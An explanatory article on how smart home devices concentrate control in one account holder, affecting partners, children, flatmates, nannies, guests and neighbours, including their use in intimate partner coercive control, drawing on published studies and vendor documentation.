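# Shared household devices, bystanders and technology abuse by intimate partners

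## Who controls a household device, and whom does it affect?

A smart home device is an internet-connected household object, such as a speaker, camera, lock or thermostat, that senses or acts and that someone manages through an account. Usually one member of the household buys the device, installs it and registers it in their own name, but it affects other people too. A doorbell camera films whoever comes up the path, a thermostat sets the temperature for the whole flat, and a lock controls entry for people who have never seen its settings. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, pointed out that such systems change the physical surroundings of everyone in the home but often work poorly for multiple users. Some lacked even basic access control, the rules a system enforces on who may see or do what.

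### What the devices record and do

Amazon's Echo speakers run a voice assistant called Alexa. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device checks nearby sound for a wake word, by default without storing or sending any of it. When it detects the word, it turns on a blue light and streams the request to Amazon's servers, along with the fraction of a second of audio before the wake word. Amazon transcribes the speech, acts on it, and saves the recording and transcript under one Amazon account. The account holder is the person whose account the device belongs to and who can grant or remove other people's access. That person can later play the audio and read Alexa's replies, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. The account holder can also have recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save none, but Amazon still keeps the transcripts for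 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation if no recordings are saved.

Some recordings begin by mistake because the device takes another word for the wake word. Follow Up Mode, which Amazon switches on when a customer joins the newer Alexa+ service, lets people make a second request without repeating the wake word. Amazon concedes that Alexa may then treat a remark to someone else in the room as a request. The history can therefore include people who were not addressing the device.

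Other devices keep simpler records. A lock can list each locking and unlocking in order, as Google's *Learn about Nest × Yale Lock History in the Nest app* shows for one model, and a doorbell camera offers live video and a list of past events. Google may keep device and household history in its Home app for up to 60 days, but thermostat history for up to two years. Visitors probably think about the thermostat less than any other device, yet someone with months of heating data could guess when people sleep, leave and come back.

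People can also control many of these devices from a distance. August's *How to Set Smart Lock Access Levels* explains that a lock's owners can operate it remotely through a Wi-Fi bridge, while guests' phones must be within Bluetooth range.

### How one account ends up in charge

Setup ties a device to one person. In the app for Google's Nest products, the Owner is the person who created the account and added the first product, according to Google's *Learn about Family Accounts and how to share access*. The lock maker Yale sends invited guests a link to its app. Guests who then try to set up the lock as a new device cannot finish because it already belongs to someone else's account, according to Yale's *How to Invite Guests to Your Smart Lock*.

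Anyone who accepts the device terms that Amazon published in October 2024 agrees to them on behalf of all members of the household and others who use the device under that account, although the other residents sign nothing. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) notes that Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, treats itself only as a data processor and the device's owner as the data controller, the legal term for the party that decides why and how to use personal data.

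Early products gave a second person either full access or none. *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* (Jang, Chhabra and Prasad, 2017) described devices that one relative bought and linked to a personal account but the whole household shared. Any relative could hear the account holder's text messages through an Echo, or order goods on the account holder's credit card. The account holder and the rest of the household were exposed to each other, and to a degree they still are. Amazon warns that notes a customer asks Alexa+ to remember may be accessible to anyone who uses the customer's devices.

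Manufacturers have since added more levels of access. Google introduced a Member role below its full Admin role, with separate switches for Activity (the history) and Settings. Ring's *Adding and managing Shared Users* once listed only owners and shared users, but its *Managing permissions for users* now lists Limited, Standard and Advanced levels, and an Advanced user can manage other users. Access still starts with the account holder, who decides whom to invite and at what level. On Ring, only the owner can delete recordings. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found a similar limit in the apps it examined, where deletion is possible only through the primary user's account.

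The same people mostly control revocation, the removal of access that a person once had. A Google Admin can remove anyone from the home, including another Admin, and Google notifies the person who loses access. According to Yale, a lock may disappear from someone's app because the owner removed that person or because the lock was reset. If the person who set up a Nest thermostat, lock or camera leaves the home in Google's app, the remaining members lose access to that device.

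### Pilots, passengers and bystanders

The person who holds the account is often, but not always, the person who runs the devices. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) distinguish "pilot users", who introduce new functions to a smart home, from "passenger users", the household members who use what someone else chose and configured. Their survey and interviews indicated that this split is common in homes with several users. The devices tended to reflect the pilot users' values, which made it harder for passenger users to fit the devices into their daily lives.

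A bystander is a person whom a device senses or affects but who has no say in its installation or setup. In *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, Saqib, He and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers and found no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers apply it only to people who never use the device. Some include visitors who use it occasionally. Others also include residents who use it every day but did not choose it and have little control over its configuration. The review uses the broadest definition, which covers anyone whom a device affects and who lacks active control over its privacy settings or data collection.

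The wide sense of "bystander" is more useful for a shared home. A resident may ask the speaker for music every morning but have no access to the account that controls its settings. Without that access, she cannot find out which recordings of her exist, delete them, shorten how long Amazon keeps them, or remove another person's access. She has no more control over her own data than a dinner guest, even though she lives with the speaker. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), following earlier work by Yao and colleagues, likewise defines bystanders by their lack of ownership or meaningful control, so someone who lives in the home can still be one. However, that definition covers only data collection. It leaves out people affected by what a device does, such as someone left cold when the heating is turned down or shut out by a smart lock, even if no sensor recorded them.

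A role also attaches to a particular device. The same person may hold the speaker's account and be a bystander to the camera.

Saqib and colleagues sort bystanders first by their relationship to the home. Visiting bystanders do not live there, such as friends, relatives, cleaners, nannies, short-term renters and couriers. Live-in bystanders are long-term residents without primary control over the devices, including partners, roommates, children, tenants, live-in workers and people who share the home with someone hostile. Uninvolved bystanders have no dealings with the household when a device captures them, for example when a doorbell camera films a passer-by or a neighbour's garden.

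The review then sorts people by their relationship to the device's owner, which may matter more than whether they live in the home. An invited friend is usually roughly the owner's equal, while a cleaner works in front of her employer's camera, so the two have different worries. Most of what researchers know about these groups comes from a few rich countries. Of the 39 studies that named their participants' countries, 29 recruited entirely in the Global North, including 17 that recruited only in the United States.

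### When a partner uses the devices to control

Intimate partner violence is physical, sexual or psychological harm by a current or former partner. *Violence against women* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet, counts controlling behaviours as part of it. WHO estimates that 25.8% of women aged 15 to 49 worldwide who have been in a relationship have experienced physical or sexual violence from a husband or male partner at least once. The figure excludes male victims and women whose partners abused them only psychologically.

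Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a partner's freedom. The British government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* stresses that the pattern is purposeful and never a single incident. This makes it hard to recognise from outside. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, warns in *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* that much of the conduct might seem innocent when someone looks at one incident alone. Drawing on police guidance, the CPS explains that in many relationships one partner sometimes decides for both, but in an abusive one the decisions can become rules, with consequences for breaking them. Its list of relevant behaviour includes using smart devices to coerce, control or upset a victim.

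Technology abuse is the use of devices, accounts or software to monitor, harass or control another person. In *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which abusers used smart thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers against victim-survivors, people who are experiencing or have experienced abuse. Some of this abuse depends on hidden equipment or an account the abuser has no right to use, but some requires only the ordinary screen that any account holder sees. Cutting off an abuser's access can be laborious. *From smart cars to tracking devices*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists phones, watches, car apps, vacuum cleaners, doorbells, modems and home hubs as separate places where someone must reset or revoke access, and any one of them is easy to miss.

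### One household and four devices

In a hypothetical household, Alex bought and set up a doorbell camera, a speaker, a lock and a thermostat, and holds all four accounts. Alex's partner Bea and a teenager also live there. A cleaner comes once a week, and a friend is staying overnight.

Suppose the doorbell follows Ring's rules, the speaker Amazon's, the lock Yale's and the thermostat Google's. Alex has given Bea Limited access to the doorbell, guest access to the lock, and Google membership with Settings switched on and Activity switched off. The teenager has only guest access to the lock. The cleaner and the friend each have a door code, and the cleaner's works one morning a week.

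| Person | Can see | Can change or operate | Can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Doorbell video, speaker recordings and transcripts, lock activity, thermostat history | All settings on all four devices, and other people's access | Other people; the devices; doorbell, speaker and thermostat history |
| Bea | Live doorbell video and past events; who else belongs to the Google home | The door, through the app; thermostat settings | Thermostat automations; herself from the Google home |
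| Teenager | No video or history | The door, through the app | Nothing |
| Cleaner | No video or history | The door, by code, during set hours | Nothing |
| Overnight guest | No video or history | The door, by code, until it expires | Nothing |

The table covers only what the accounts allow. All five people can talk to the speaker, and any of them can press the button that cuts power to its microphones, if they know about it and feel free to use it in someone else's kitchen.

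Alex is the account holder and the pilot user. Bea is a passenger user. She is also a live-in bystander to the speaker, because its history contains her requests and she cannot open it. Amazon gives the name "Alex" as an example of a word that can wake the speaker by mistake, so when Bea calls her partner from the next room, the speaker may record her and save the audio in Alex's history. The cleaner and the overnight guest are visiting bystanders. The neighbour across the street, whom the doorbell films every morning, is an uninvolved bystander and is not in the table. Ring's app lets shared users look up the account owner's details, which helps Bea but not the neighbour.

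Nobody can tell from these settings how Alex will behave. If Alex is considerate, Bea may go for years without caring whose name is on the accounts. A controlling Alex could use the same permissions to read the lock's activity feed, play back what Bea said to the speaker, or take away her access to the door, and she could do none of this in return. Like Alex, she can watch the doorbell video and change the heating from her phone, but only for as long as Alex leaves her access in place. Alex also decides whether to make her an owner of the lock and an Admin in Google's app. AI assistants raise a similar problem if their memory, permissions and goals also centre on one person while their actions affect many.

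## How does control come to rest with one member of a household?

One person usually gains control of a household's devices gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. Alex, in the household described above, may have bought a speaker in one sale and a doorbell in the next, set up both because somebody had to, and noticed only much later that no one else could delete a recording or let a guest in through the smart lock. Interview studies describe a similar pattern in homes where nobody mentions abuse. Each step takes little effort but makes the same person more likely to take the next one.

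### From buying a device to repairing it

The household member who enjoys new technology usually buys the devices, according to earlier research reviewed by Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) in *Owning and Sharing*. The others may not care, or may object. In *You, Me, and IoT*, Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2022) surveyed 508 people in the United States who shared a home and had at least one connected device. Of these, 22% were less interested in such products than others in the household, and 14% reported disagreements over whether to have them.

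People who buy shared devices do not always consult the rest of the household first. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) studied the "drivers" who bring devices into a home. According to Meng and colleagues' summary, drivers did not consult the people they lived with, either because those people were passive about the technology or because the relationship was unequal. Other research in Meng and colleagues' review found that partners and flatmates expect to be consulted. Both findings can be true, since people who expect to be consulted may still not be. The first round of the Jordanian research in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* found that unequal economic power and women's weaker position in the household also shaped who controlled the devices.

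A person interested in gadgets gains control over them by installing them. The installer enters an email address, picks a password, points the camera and decides whose phone gets the alerts. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that the person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. That person also tends to be the only account holder, so one person has both the knowledge of the device and the permissions to control it.

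Somebody then has to learn the apps. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 survey responses from people with at least four smart devices each, and interviewed eight of them. Participants constantly switched between three ways of controlling their devices: a hub such as Google Home or Alexa that works with many brands, the manufacturer's own app, and the buttons or switches on the device. Hubs became more attractive as the number of devices grew, but they often lacked functions that the manufacturer's app had. One interviewee, for example, could see a thermostat's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home. Another, with nearly 50 devices, found it hard to remember what each was called, and a third had to relearn how to set a routine every time. All of them owned and ran their systems. A passenger user who rarely opens the app would probably do worse,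 and Zaidi and colleagues found that people who rarely used one method of control were especially likely to look for a function in the wrong place.

Automations extend the installer's control, because a rule keeps running when the person who wrote it is out. Some apps also tie the rule to its author's account. One of the eight interviewees said that if he added a routine in the Tapo app, his wife could not change it. Limits like this pushed people towards shared hubs, which had their own limits. Other automations follow one person's phone. A respondent to the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues had a thermostat that switched to energy-saving mode based on the location of his wife's phone, so he had to override it by hand when she went out and he stayed in. Presumably somebody chose one phone during setup and did not revisit the choice.

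An ordinary wall switch needs no account, app or training, so everyone in the house can use it equally. People in the study by Zaidi and colleagues often used physical controls when a hub or app failed. Some pilot users remove that option. The husband of another of Apthorpe's respondents fitted smart bulbs and taped over the light switches, so the family had to ask Alexa for light. The respondent could no longer turn off the lamp silently once the children had fallen asleep, and Alexa sometimes failed to recognise what the children said.

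Repairs complete the shift of control to one person. In the survey by Zaidi and colleagues, 65% of participants recalled a device that had not worked as intended, and 28% had repeated trouble. Half restarted the device and only 12% contacted technical support, so most repairs took place at home. The person who makes them learns something each time (one interviewee said that past problems had taught him what to do now), and the rest of the household comes to rely on that person. A researcher at Oslo Metropolitan University found that residents who have to live with technology they did not bring home can be vulnerable when it malfunctions. Neither these residents nor their partners recognised minor repairs as housework. The pilot user who makes the repairs may therefore be doing a good deal of unpaid, unrecognised work, and may feel entitled to the final say in return.

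Aagaard (2022) calls this work digital housekeeping and argues that it creates a new point of control in the home. It could shift chores between men and women, because it includes tasks traditionally associated with women, such as decorating and keeping track of what the household needs, or it could reinforce the existing division. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) reports earlier research in which smart homes mirrored a household's existing power relations, such as those between parent and child, and gave drivers more functions than anyone else.

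### When one person's settings bind the others

The clearest early evidence of how this affects other residents comes from *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes* (Zeng, Mare and Roesner, 2017). In February 2017 the researchers interviewed fifteen people who lived in smart homes. Twelve ran the system themselves, and three lived with one that someone else ran. Residents who had not set up the devices generally understood them less well and thought less about security. They often did not have the apps on their phones, because they could ask the speaker instead or had no interest in the apps. One woman, whose husband had programmed their complicated system, said she did not know whether she believed his assurance that nobody could hack into it.

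In three of the households, this gap gave one person power over others. In one, a participant had locked the thermostat so that his wife couldn't change it, because cooling cost money. She complained of the heat, and he suggested that she stand under the ceiling fan. In another, a participant used the smart lock to see when his wife and children came home, and had written software that detected which phones had joined the home network. His wife hated this and stopped connecting her phone to the Wi-Fi. Zeng and colleagues thought he was experimenting with his system and meant no harm, but he had still built a record of when she was home.

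In the third household, the person in charge did not live there. A student rented a room in a house where the landlord had installed an Echo, a camera and smart lights, all on the landlord's accounts. The residents held a party without telling the woman who coordinated the house, and someone unplugged the kitchen camera to charge a phone. The camera's service automatically emailed her the last picture it had taken. She was amused, and the student was not worried about the landlord's access, but other tenants might have reason to worry.

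Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024), in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, used an online survey and an analysis of Reddit posts to study homes whose residents are not related. Each flatmate may be the pilot user of some devices and a bystander to the rest, while the landlord controls others from outside. Unlike a pilot user in a family, the landlord does not live with the people affected and can more easily avoid their complaints. Most people who lived with a landlord's shared smart devices had never received details of what data the devices collected and had never signed an agreement about it.

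The fifteen interviews show what can happen but not how often. The researchers recruited most participants through mailing lists and online forums for enthusiasts or through their own social media, and the sample included no one who had refused smart devices. Only three participants said they worried about another resident spying, but most of the sample (twelve people) were administrators, who are the least likely to have that worry.

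According to Apthorpe and colleagues, Geeng and Roesner grouped household tensions over smart devices by when they arise: while people choose and install a device, during normal use, when something goes wrong, and over the long term. They traced many of these tensions to differences in power, agency, technical skill and interest. *Learning to live in a smart home*, which followed ten households through a nine-month field trial, also found the technology technically and socially disruptive. In Apthorpe's survey, 20% of respondents said that devices had caused tension by not working as expected, compared with 12% who had disagreed about who should control them. Ordinary households seem to argue more about devices that fail than about who controls them, although people may find it harder to recognize unequal control in their own home.

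### How many people are passengers?

Nobody has a good figure for how common the split between pilot and passenger users is. Koshy and colleagues called it common, based on a survey on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and a series of one-hour interviews. They also found that the split shaped the habits people formed around their devices. Pattnaik and colleagues read the same study as describing a spectrum, on which pilot users try to accommodate passengers but put their own needs first.

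*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) provides a rough estimate, although its survey had a different purpose. About 78% of respondents had set up their connected devices themselves, and 21% said that someone else had. This probably understates the share of passengers, the people who use devices that someone else runs. If one of two adults in a home runs the devices, a survey that reached both would count half of them as passengers. But passengers may not think of the devices as theirs and so may never reach the question, and a fifth of the sample lived alone and so could not be passengers. Setting up a device once is also not quite the same as running it for years.

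Control may be split differently outside the United States and Europe, where most of this research took place. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026) studied how parents and children in Taiwan agree on sensible energy use at home. Family members adjusted their habits to one another as their needs changed, but some had more experience than others of configuring and adjusting the technology. The paper argues that many smart home systems come with a fixed idea of efficiency and give residents little help when they disagree.

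### Shared speakers and shared accounts

A smart speaker exposes the account holder and the rest of the household to each other. Meng and colleagues list messages, shopping and calendar entries among the things that a speaker may open to anyone within earshot. In the interviews by Apthorpe and colleagues, one mother's youngest son used an Echo to put hundreds of dollars' worth of toys in the family's Amazon cart, and she caught the order only at the last second. Relatives staying with a participant in the 2017 study added something rude to his shopping list and then told Alexa to order it. Alexa asked for confirmation, and they let him say no.

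Manufacturers offer partial remedies, such as letting owners add several accounts to a speaker or train it to recognise voices. According to the research that Meng and colleagues review, few owners know about these features and fewer use them. Most people who live with someone else's speaker also do not know that anyone can look up or delete past requests.

Meng and colleagues then interviewed 19 people in Britain. Ten either held the account for a speaker at home or lived with someone who did, and nine had encountered speakers only as visitors. People who regularly used a speaker at home thought of themselves as its owners even when they had not bought it and had no access to the account. They understood how it worked no better than visitors did. The participants were mostly students and young professionals, so long-married couples might feel differently. Still, the result casts doubt on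 treating a resident's relaxed attitude as evidence that they have some control.

Couples often share accounts on purpose. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (Song, You and Lee, 2021) cites earlier studies which found that partners share an account to support the relationship, to feel closer and to keep track of what the other is doing. The last motive is more troubling than the other two, but it is probably harmless in many relationships.

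Song and colleagues studied film and music subscriptions by surveying 160 people in South Korea and interviewing 31 people who used 13 accounts. These services are a useful comparison because they give everyone nearly equal technical control. Anyone with the password can change the settings or open another person's profile, and only the payment details stay separate. Even so, people did not feel equal. Where one person paid and let the others join, everyone regarded the payer as the owner. Where users split the cost, they described the account as joint property, but the person who had opened it still had a stronger claim, and the two ideas conflicted when the arrangement broke down. Adding another administrator to a household device might lead to the same problem. Bea could have every permission that Alex has and still feel that she ought to ask first, because Alex paid for the device.

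### Parents and teenagers

Parents have responsibilities towards their children that partners and flatmates do not have towards one another, so some monitoring at home is unremarkable. It tends to cause conflict as the child grows up. A mother interviewed by Apthorpe and colleagues had about six cameras in the main areas of her home, mostly for security. Her son began to object when he was a teenager, calling them an invasion of privacy, and she described the conflict as ongoing. She insisted that the cameras were not there to spy on him, which is plausible, but they film him whatever her intentions.

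Children also get caught by devices that nobody set up to monitor them. A young woman told the same researchers about a loud party her brothers held at home. Her boyfriend rang the bell, and the doorbell recorded him carrying about ten pizzas into the house, which gave her parents evidence of the party. Apthorpe and colleagues also cite 2014 interviews by Ur and others, in which parents and children wanted different things from front-door surveillance.

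Of Apthorpe's 508 respondents, 15% agreed that they had used connected products to monitor someone else's behaviour, but only 9% agreed that someone in the household had monitored them. Children may explain part of the gap, because the respondents were adults, and people in households of four to six were significantly more likely to report monitoring than those in households of two. Some people may also have been monitored without knowing it. The question did not cover whom the respondents had monitored or whether that person knew, so the 15% probably includes both parents checking on a baby and people checking on a spouse.

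The same devices can also reduce conflict in a family. One parent had put Echo speakers in the children's rooms to remind them to tidy up and get ready for bed, and found that everyone got along better now that the nagging came from a machine. A child might still feel bossed about, but the children were not surveyed.

### Are the passengers content, or do they lack alternatives?

The case that connected devices benefit households is fairly strong. In Apthorpe's survey, 49% of respondents said that connected products had improved their relationships at home, while 23% said that the products had caused disagreements. Nearly three-quarters agreed that the devices had simplified everyday tasks. One respondent's household had stopped arguing about the temperature because the thermostat set itself, and another no longer quarrelled about who had forgotten to lock the door. Of the 36 respondents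 who lived with someone with special needs, 66% said that the devices had helped that person. One mother said that her autistic son could now ask Alexa the endless questions that his parents could not answer. *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, an ethnographic study of 31 Australian early adopters, found that they saw protecting the home as a way of caring for the people in it.

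These figures make smart homes look slightly better than they are. Three-quarters of Apthorpe's respondents owned a games console and 64% a smart television, but only 13% had a smart thermostat and 13% a security camera. Some of the improvements in relationships came from watching films together, which is little evidence of what it is like to live with a lock or camera that someone else controls. Also, only one person per household answered the survey, and a pilot user who loves the new lights may sincerely report that the whole family loves them even if the others don't.

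Delegation can still be a sensible choice. One interviewee in the study by Zaidi and colleagues did not much care which brand they used, and had a partner who wanted everything to run through Alexa. Partners rarely both want to compare thermostats or do the tax return. Someone who hands over the job loses very little if they can take it back. Trust can also make delegation reasonable, within limits. In a survey by Pattnaik and colleagues, 85% of respondents in shared homes trusted the people they lived with, although about half still thought that devices were less secure there than in a family home.

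For this kind of delegation to differ from resignation, the passenger would, at a minimum, need to have had a say before the device arrived, know roughly what it records, and be able to say no later without a fight. Some households in these studies meet these conditions. One of Apthorpe's respondents bought an Echo to play music, found that his wife was nervous about it listening to their conversations, and returned it. Households that had disagreed about devices most often dealt with it by discussing appropriate use. Changing settings was the next most common response.

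Other household members don't know enough about the devices. A woman who lived with an Echo assumed that her partner, who cared about privacy, had set up some protections, but she didn't know what they were. A man who shared a house with three others thought the security cameras were just a deterrent and was shocked to learn that they were recording. The roommate who had installed them asked him not to tell anybody. Before he found out, he would presumably have told a survey that he had no complaints about the cameras, and perhaps the housemates who were never told would have said the same.

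Settling a dispute by changing a device's settings also depends on the person who can open them. A flatmate who dislikes a microphone can ask the account holder to turn it off, and one of Apthorpe's respondents turned one off for an anxious housemate. The housemate then read that switching off the microphone does not work. He had no obvious way to check, so his agreement depended on trusting the device as well as the people who had bought it.

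The available studies don't show how many contented passengers would choose the same arrangement again. Researchers have mostly asked people how they feel about the home they already have, and someone who has never had access to the settings may not miss it. A better test would offer passengers equal control and observe how they used it over several months, as Zeng and Roesner began to do on a small scale with a prototype app. Even then, passengers might ignore the new controls because they were happy, busy, or unwilling to start an argument.

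Equal access might not have helped the family with the taped-over light switches. Nothing technical stopped the respondent from peeling off the tape. The respondent and the husband had argued about it a couple of times, and it had become clear that his excitement about a smart home outweighed what the rest of the family wanted. "Now I just deal with it," the respondent wrote.

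## What do guests, domestic workers and neighbours know and want?

Guests, cleaners, nannies and neighbours have fewer chances than residents to argue with the person who installed a device, and they may not know what it records or even that it is there. Saqib and colleagues collected the research on these people published up to 31 August 2024. They first searched three computing databases for papers about smart homes, bystanders and privacy, and found 76 papers, of which 21 were relevant. Other researchers had used different terms for the same people, such as "incidental user", so the reviewers searched again with more terms and found 433. They also followed citations backwards and forwards, and ended up with 63 papers. They excluded work without peer review, studies of home health monitoring, and most studies that had asked only device owners.

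Almost all of the studies found that people worried about their privacy around other people's devices, whether or not they thought they had much claim to privacy in someone else's home. Many complained that the owner had not told them about a device. Others knew about the device but not what it recorded, how long the data was kept or who could see it. They had no control because they could not open the settings, and they rarely had a real chance to consent. A nanny who keeps working after she hears about a camera may seem to have agreed to it, although her only other option was to quit. People also feared misuse of the data, including spying, harassment with private recordings, and unfair treatment by an employer or landlord. Some worried that an owner might cover a recording light, that a manufacturer might sell the data, or that a hacker might steal it.

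These are mostly worries people described in interviews, so we cannot tell from the review how often they come true. Most of the studies also come from a few rich countries. Four took place in Jordan, where domestic workers who wear a hijab objected to cameras partly because they might be filmed without it. Researchers who interviewed people only in California or Berlin could easily miss that concern.

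### What people notice

In *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) studied "incidental users", people who encounter devices that someone else owns and configures. They held five focus groups with 21 people, then surveyed 386 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and race. Of the survey respondents, 91% had been incidental users. Eighty per cent had seen a device at the home of a friend or relative, and 53% at a neighbour's. About a third went into other people's homes for work, and 63% of those had seen a device there.

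These figures count only the devices that people noticed, so they understate how many people the devices affect. One respondent reported never paying attention to such things. A focus group participant described a house with sensors all over it and had no idea what they were for. Some people also have more trouble spotting devices. Saqib and colleagues cite research by Zhao and others on visitors with visual impairments, who cannot simply look around a room for cameras. They also cite a study by Yao and others in which houseguests disliked devices that they could mistake for children's toys.

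Asking the owner may not help much. In *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes*, Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 200 owners of smart home devices and 100 people who had never owned one. Of the owners, 70% understood their own devices' data practices only partly or not at all, and 80% would not tell a visitor what types of data the devices collected. Of the non-owners, 62% did not expect to be told. A guest may therefore not think to ask, and a host who is asked may not know the answer. Alshehri and colleagues also examined 17 devices and their privacy policies. They found nothing about bystanders' privacy for 15 of them, and only advice that owners should be considerate for the other two.

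### How many people mind?

The two surveys' results seem to conflict. Alshehri and colleagues found that 72% of the non-owners were concerned about their privacy in other people's smart homes. Cobb and colleagues asked people to rate four types of device in five situations, and only 20% of the 7,704 ratings were negative, while nearly half were positive.

The questions and the samples differed. Alshehri and colleagues asked only about privacy, and their respondents had never owned a device and may be warier than most. Cobb and colleagues told people to weigh privacy against usefulness, and their ratings include devices in the respondents' own homes. Someone can worry about what a friend's speaker records and still enjoy the music. Probably most people have some concern about other people's devices, and a minority would rather the devices were not there. Many of the ratings were also guesses,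 because respondents had never been in the situations they rated.

Cobb and colleagues found, surprisingly, that people who owned no devices often disliked the idea of having them at home but were less concerned about devices in homes they entered for work. The survey covered any job that takes a person into someone else's home, from a plumber who has little reason to care about a kitchen camera during an hour's visit to a nanny who may spend forty hours a week in front of it.

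Owners and bystanders also want different things when they discuss devices. Alshehri and colleagues found that 55% of the owners they surveyed accepted that bystanders have privacy rights in the owner's home, and 73% were more willing to address family and friends' concerns than strangers'. Ninety per cent of owners were more willing to negotiate over sharing data than over collecting or storing it, whereas 99% of the non-owners wanted to negotiate over collection as well as sharing. For example, an owner might promise not to show anyone a video of a guest who would have preferred the camera to stay off.

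Owners may also expect better reasons than bystanders can give. Cobb and colleagues found that some owners would first want to hear a specific concern and decide whether it was valid, but people in the focus groups mostly described a general unease. A former delivery driver said customers had asked him, through their cameras, to look left or right so they could see his face, which left him "kind of creeped out". His discomfort is understandable, but he would have a hard time proving that this harmed him.

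### Neighbours and passers-by

Researchers know least about neighbours and passers-by. Of the 63 papers in the review, only six dealt with neighbours on their own property and two with people walking past. Alshehri and colleagues excluded neighbours from their survey. Cobb and colleagues found that 38% of respondents had seen a camera at a neighbour's home. Someone who sees a neighbour's doorbell camera usually can't tell how much of the street it covers or who watches the footage.

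Saqib and colleagues report that unintended filming outdoors generally bothers people less than filming indoors, and sometimes helps them. After somebody stole a bicycle from his yard, one man in the focus groups learned that a neighbour's camera had been pointing at him. Another participant doubted that the camera's position was legal, but the man didn't mind because the footage had caught the thief. He might have felt differently if he had found out about the camera some other way.

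Owners can also set automatic rules based on what a camera detects. The review describes an earlier analysis of such rules, which found that alerts for outdoor movement could reveal a neighbour's daily routine. As of August 2024, nobody had asked bystanders what they thought of these rules.

### Who receives the data, and why

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that people judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. The theory describes each flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a nanny who appears in the background of a video of a baby's first steps would probably not object to the parents watching it. She may well object if they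 post it online, because the recipients and the terms have changed.

Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, used the theory to design a survey of 761 people in the United States. Participants read short invented scenarios about domestic work, shared housing, an overnight visit to a friend or an Airbnb stay, and judged whether particular uses of a bystander's data were acceptable. Of the details the researchers varied between scenarios, who received the data and for what purpose affected these judgements most. People found it more acceptable to share a log of someone's interactions with a device than to share audio or video. Participants in the owner role favoured different protections from those in the bystander role.

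Frik and colleagues found that survey participants considered sharing data from a smart speaker less acceptable than sharing data from a camera or lock. In interviews, however, nannies in the United States were mostly comfortable with their employers' speakers and televisions and much less comfortable with indoor cameras. The results may differ because people care about what a device is used for. As Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025) point out in *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, an employer can easily supervise a nanny with a living-room camera but not with a television. A survey participant who imagines a speaker recording being passed on to someone else is judging a different use from supervision.

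### Why parents install cameras

The nanny interviews took place in 2019 and led to a short paper with preliminary findings, then two full papers. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) analysed what 25 nannies, au pairs and babysitters said about cameras. The later paper, by Abu-Salma and colleagues, covered other devices too and compared the nannies' views with those of 16 parents who employed someone to look after their children. It used the same 25 interviews, so the two full papers count as one body of evidence about nannies. Twenty-two of the 25 nannies had worked in homes with indoor cameras, and 15 of the 16 parents had at least one. The researchers interviewed only parents who had smart devices, and none of the parents employed any of the nannies.

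Parents said they had cameras to check on their children or pets, protect the house from burglars, see whether the nanny was doing her job, and deter or discover abuse. Parents who missed their children during the day also liked to look in on them. One parent said that not everyone is bad, but that a nanny was still a stranger to both parent and daughter.

Most of the nannies had no problem with cameras meant for home security, and they expected cameras in nurseries and playrooms. Some even sympathised with parents who hid a camera because an earlier nanny had mistreated a child. Some thought cameras protected them too, since a recording could show that a child had fallen over and that nobody had hurt her. The parent who had called a nanny a stranger also argued that a camera could protect the nanny against false accusations.

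The nannies' acceptance of cameras had limits. All of them ruled out cameras in bathrooms and in their own bedrooms, and many objected to employers who watched the feed and sent corrections throughout the day. Parents tended to call these messages reminders (one imagined using the camera to tell the nanny to cut up the grapes), while nannies who received them often felt nitpicked, and some suspected the parents wanted an excuse to fire them. Several parents insisted they were checking on the child, not the nanny, but the nannies mostly saw little difference, since a camera that shows the child usually also shows whoever is holding the child.

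Bernd and colleagues use contextual integrity to explain why nannies who disliked cameras often still thought that parents had a right to use them. A nanny works in a place that is also a home and a childcare setting, and home, work and childcare each have their own norms about information. Homeowners decide what to install in their homes, employers set the conditions of work, and parents decide how to keep their children safe. The nanny's employers hold all three roles, so each set of norms tends to favour them.

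Most nannies nevertheless believed that they had a right to know about a camera. One thought that parents could install cameras in their own home without a nanny's permission, but needed her consent to film her. On this view, the nanny may refuse to work in front of the camera, though that right is of little use if she can't afford to turn down the job.

### Why workers do not ask

Most of the parents believed they should tell a nanny about indoor cameras, but fewer had done so. Only one had deliberately kept quiet. Others thought the cameras were easy to see, or assumed the nanny did not care. One parent added a second camera without mentioning it, because the nanny had not objected to the first.

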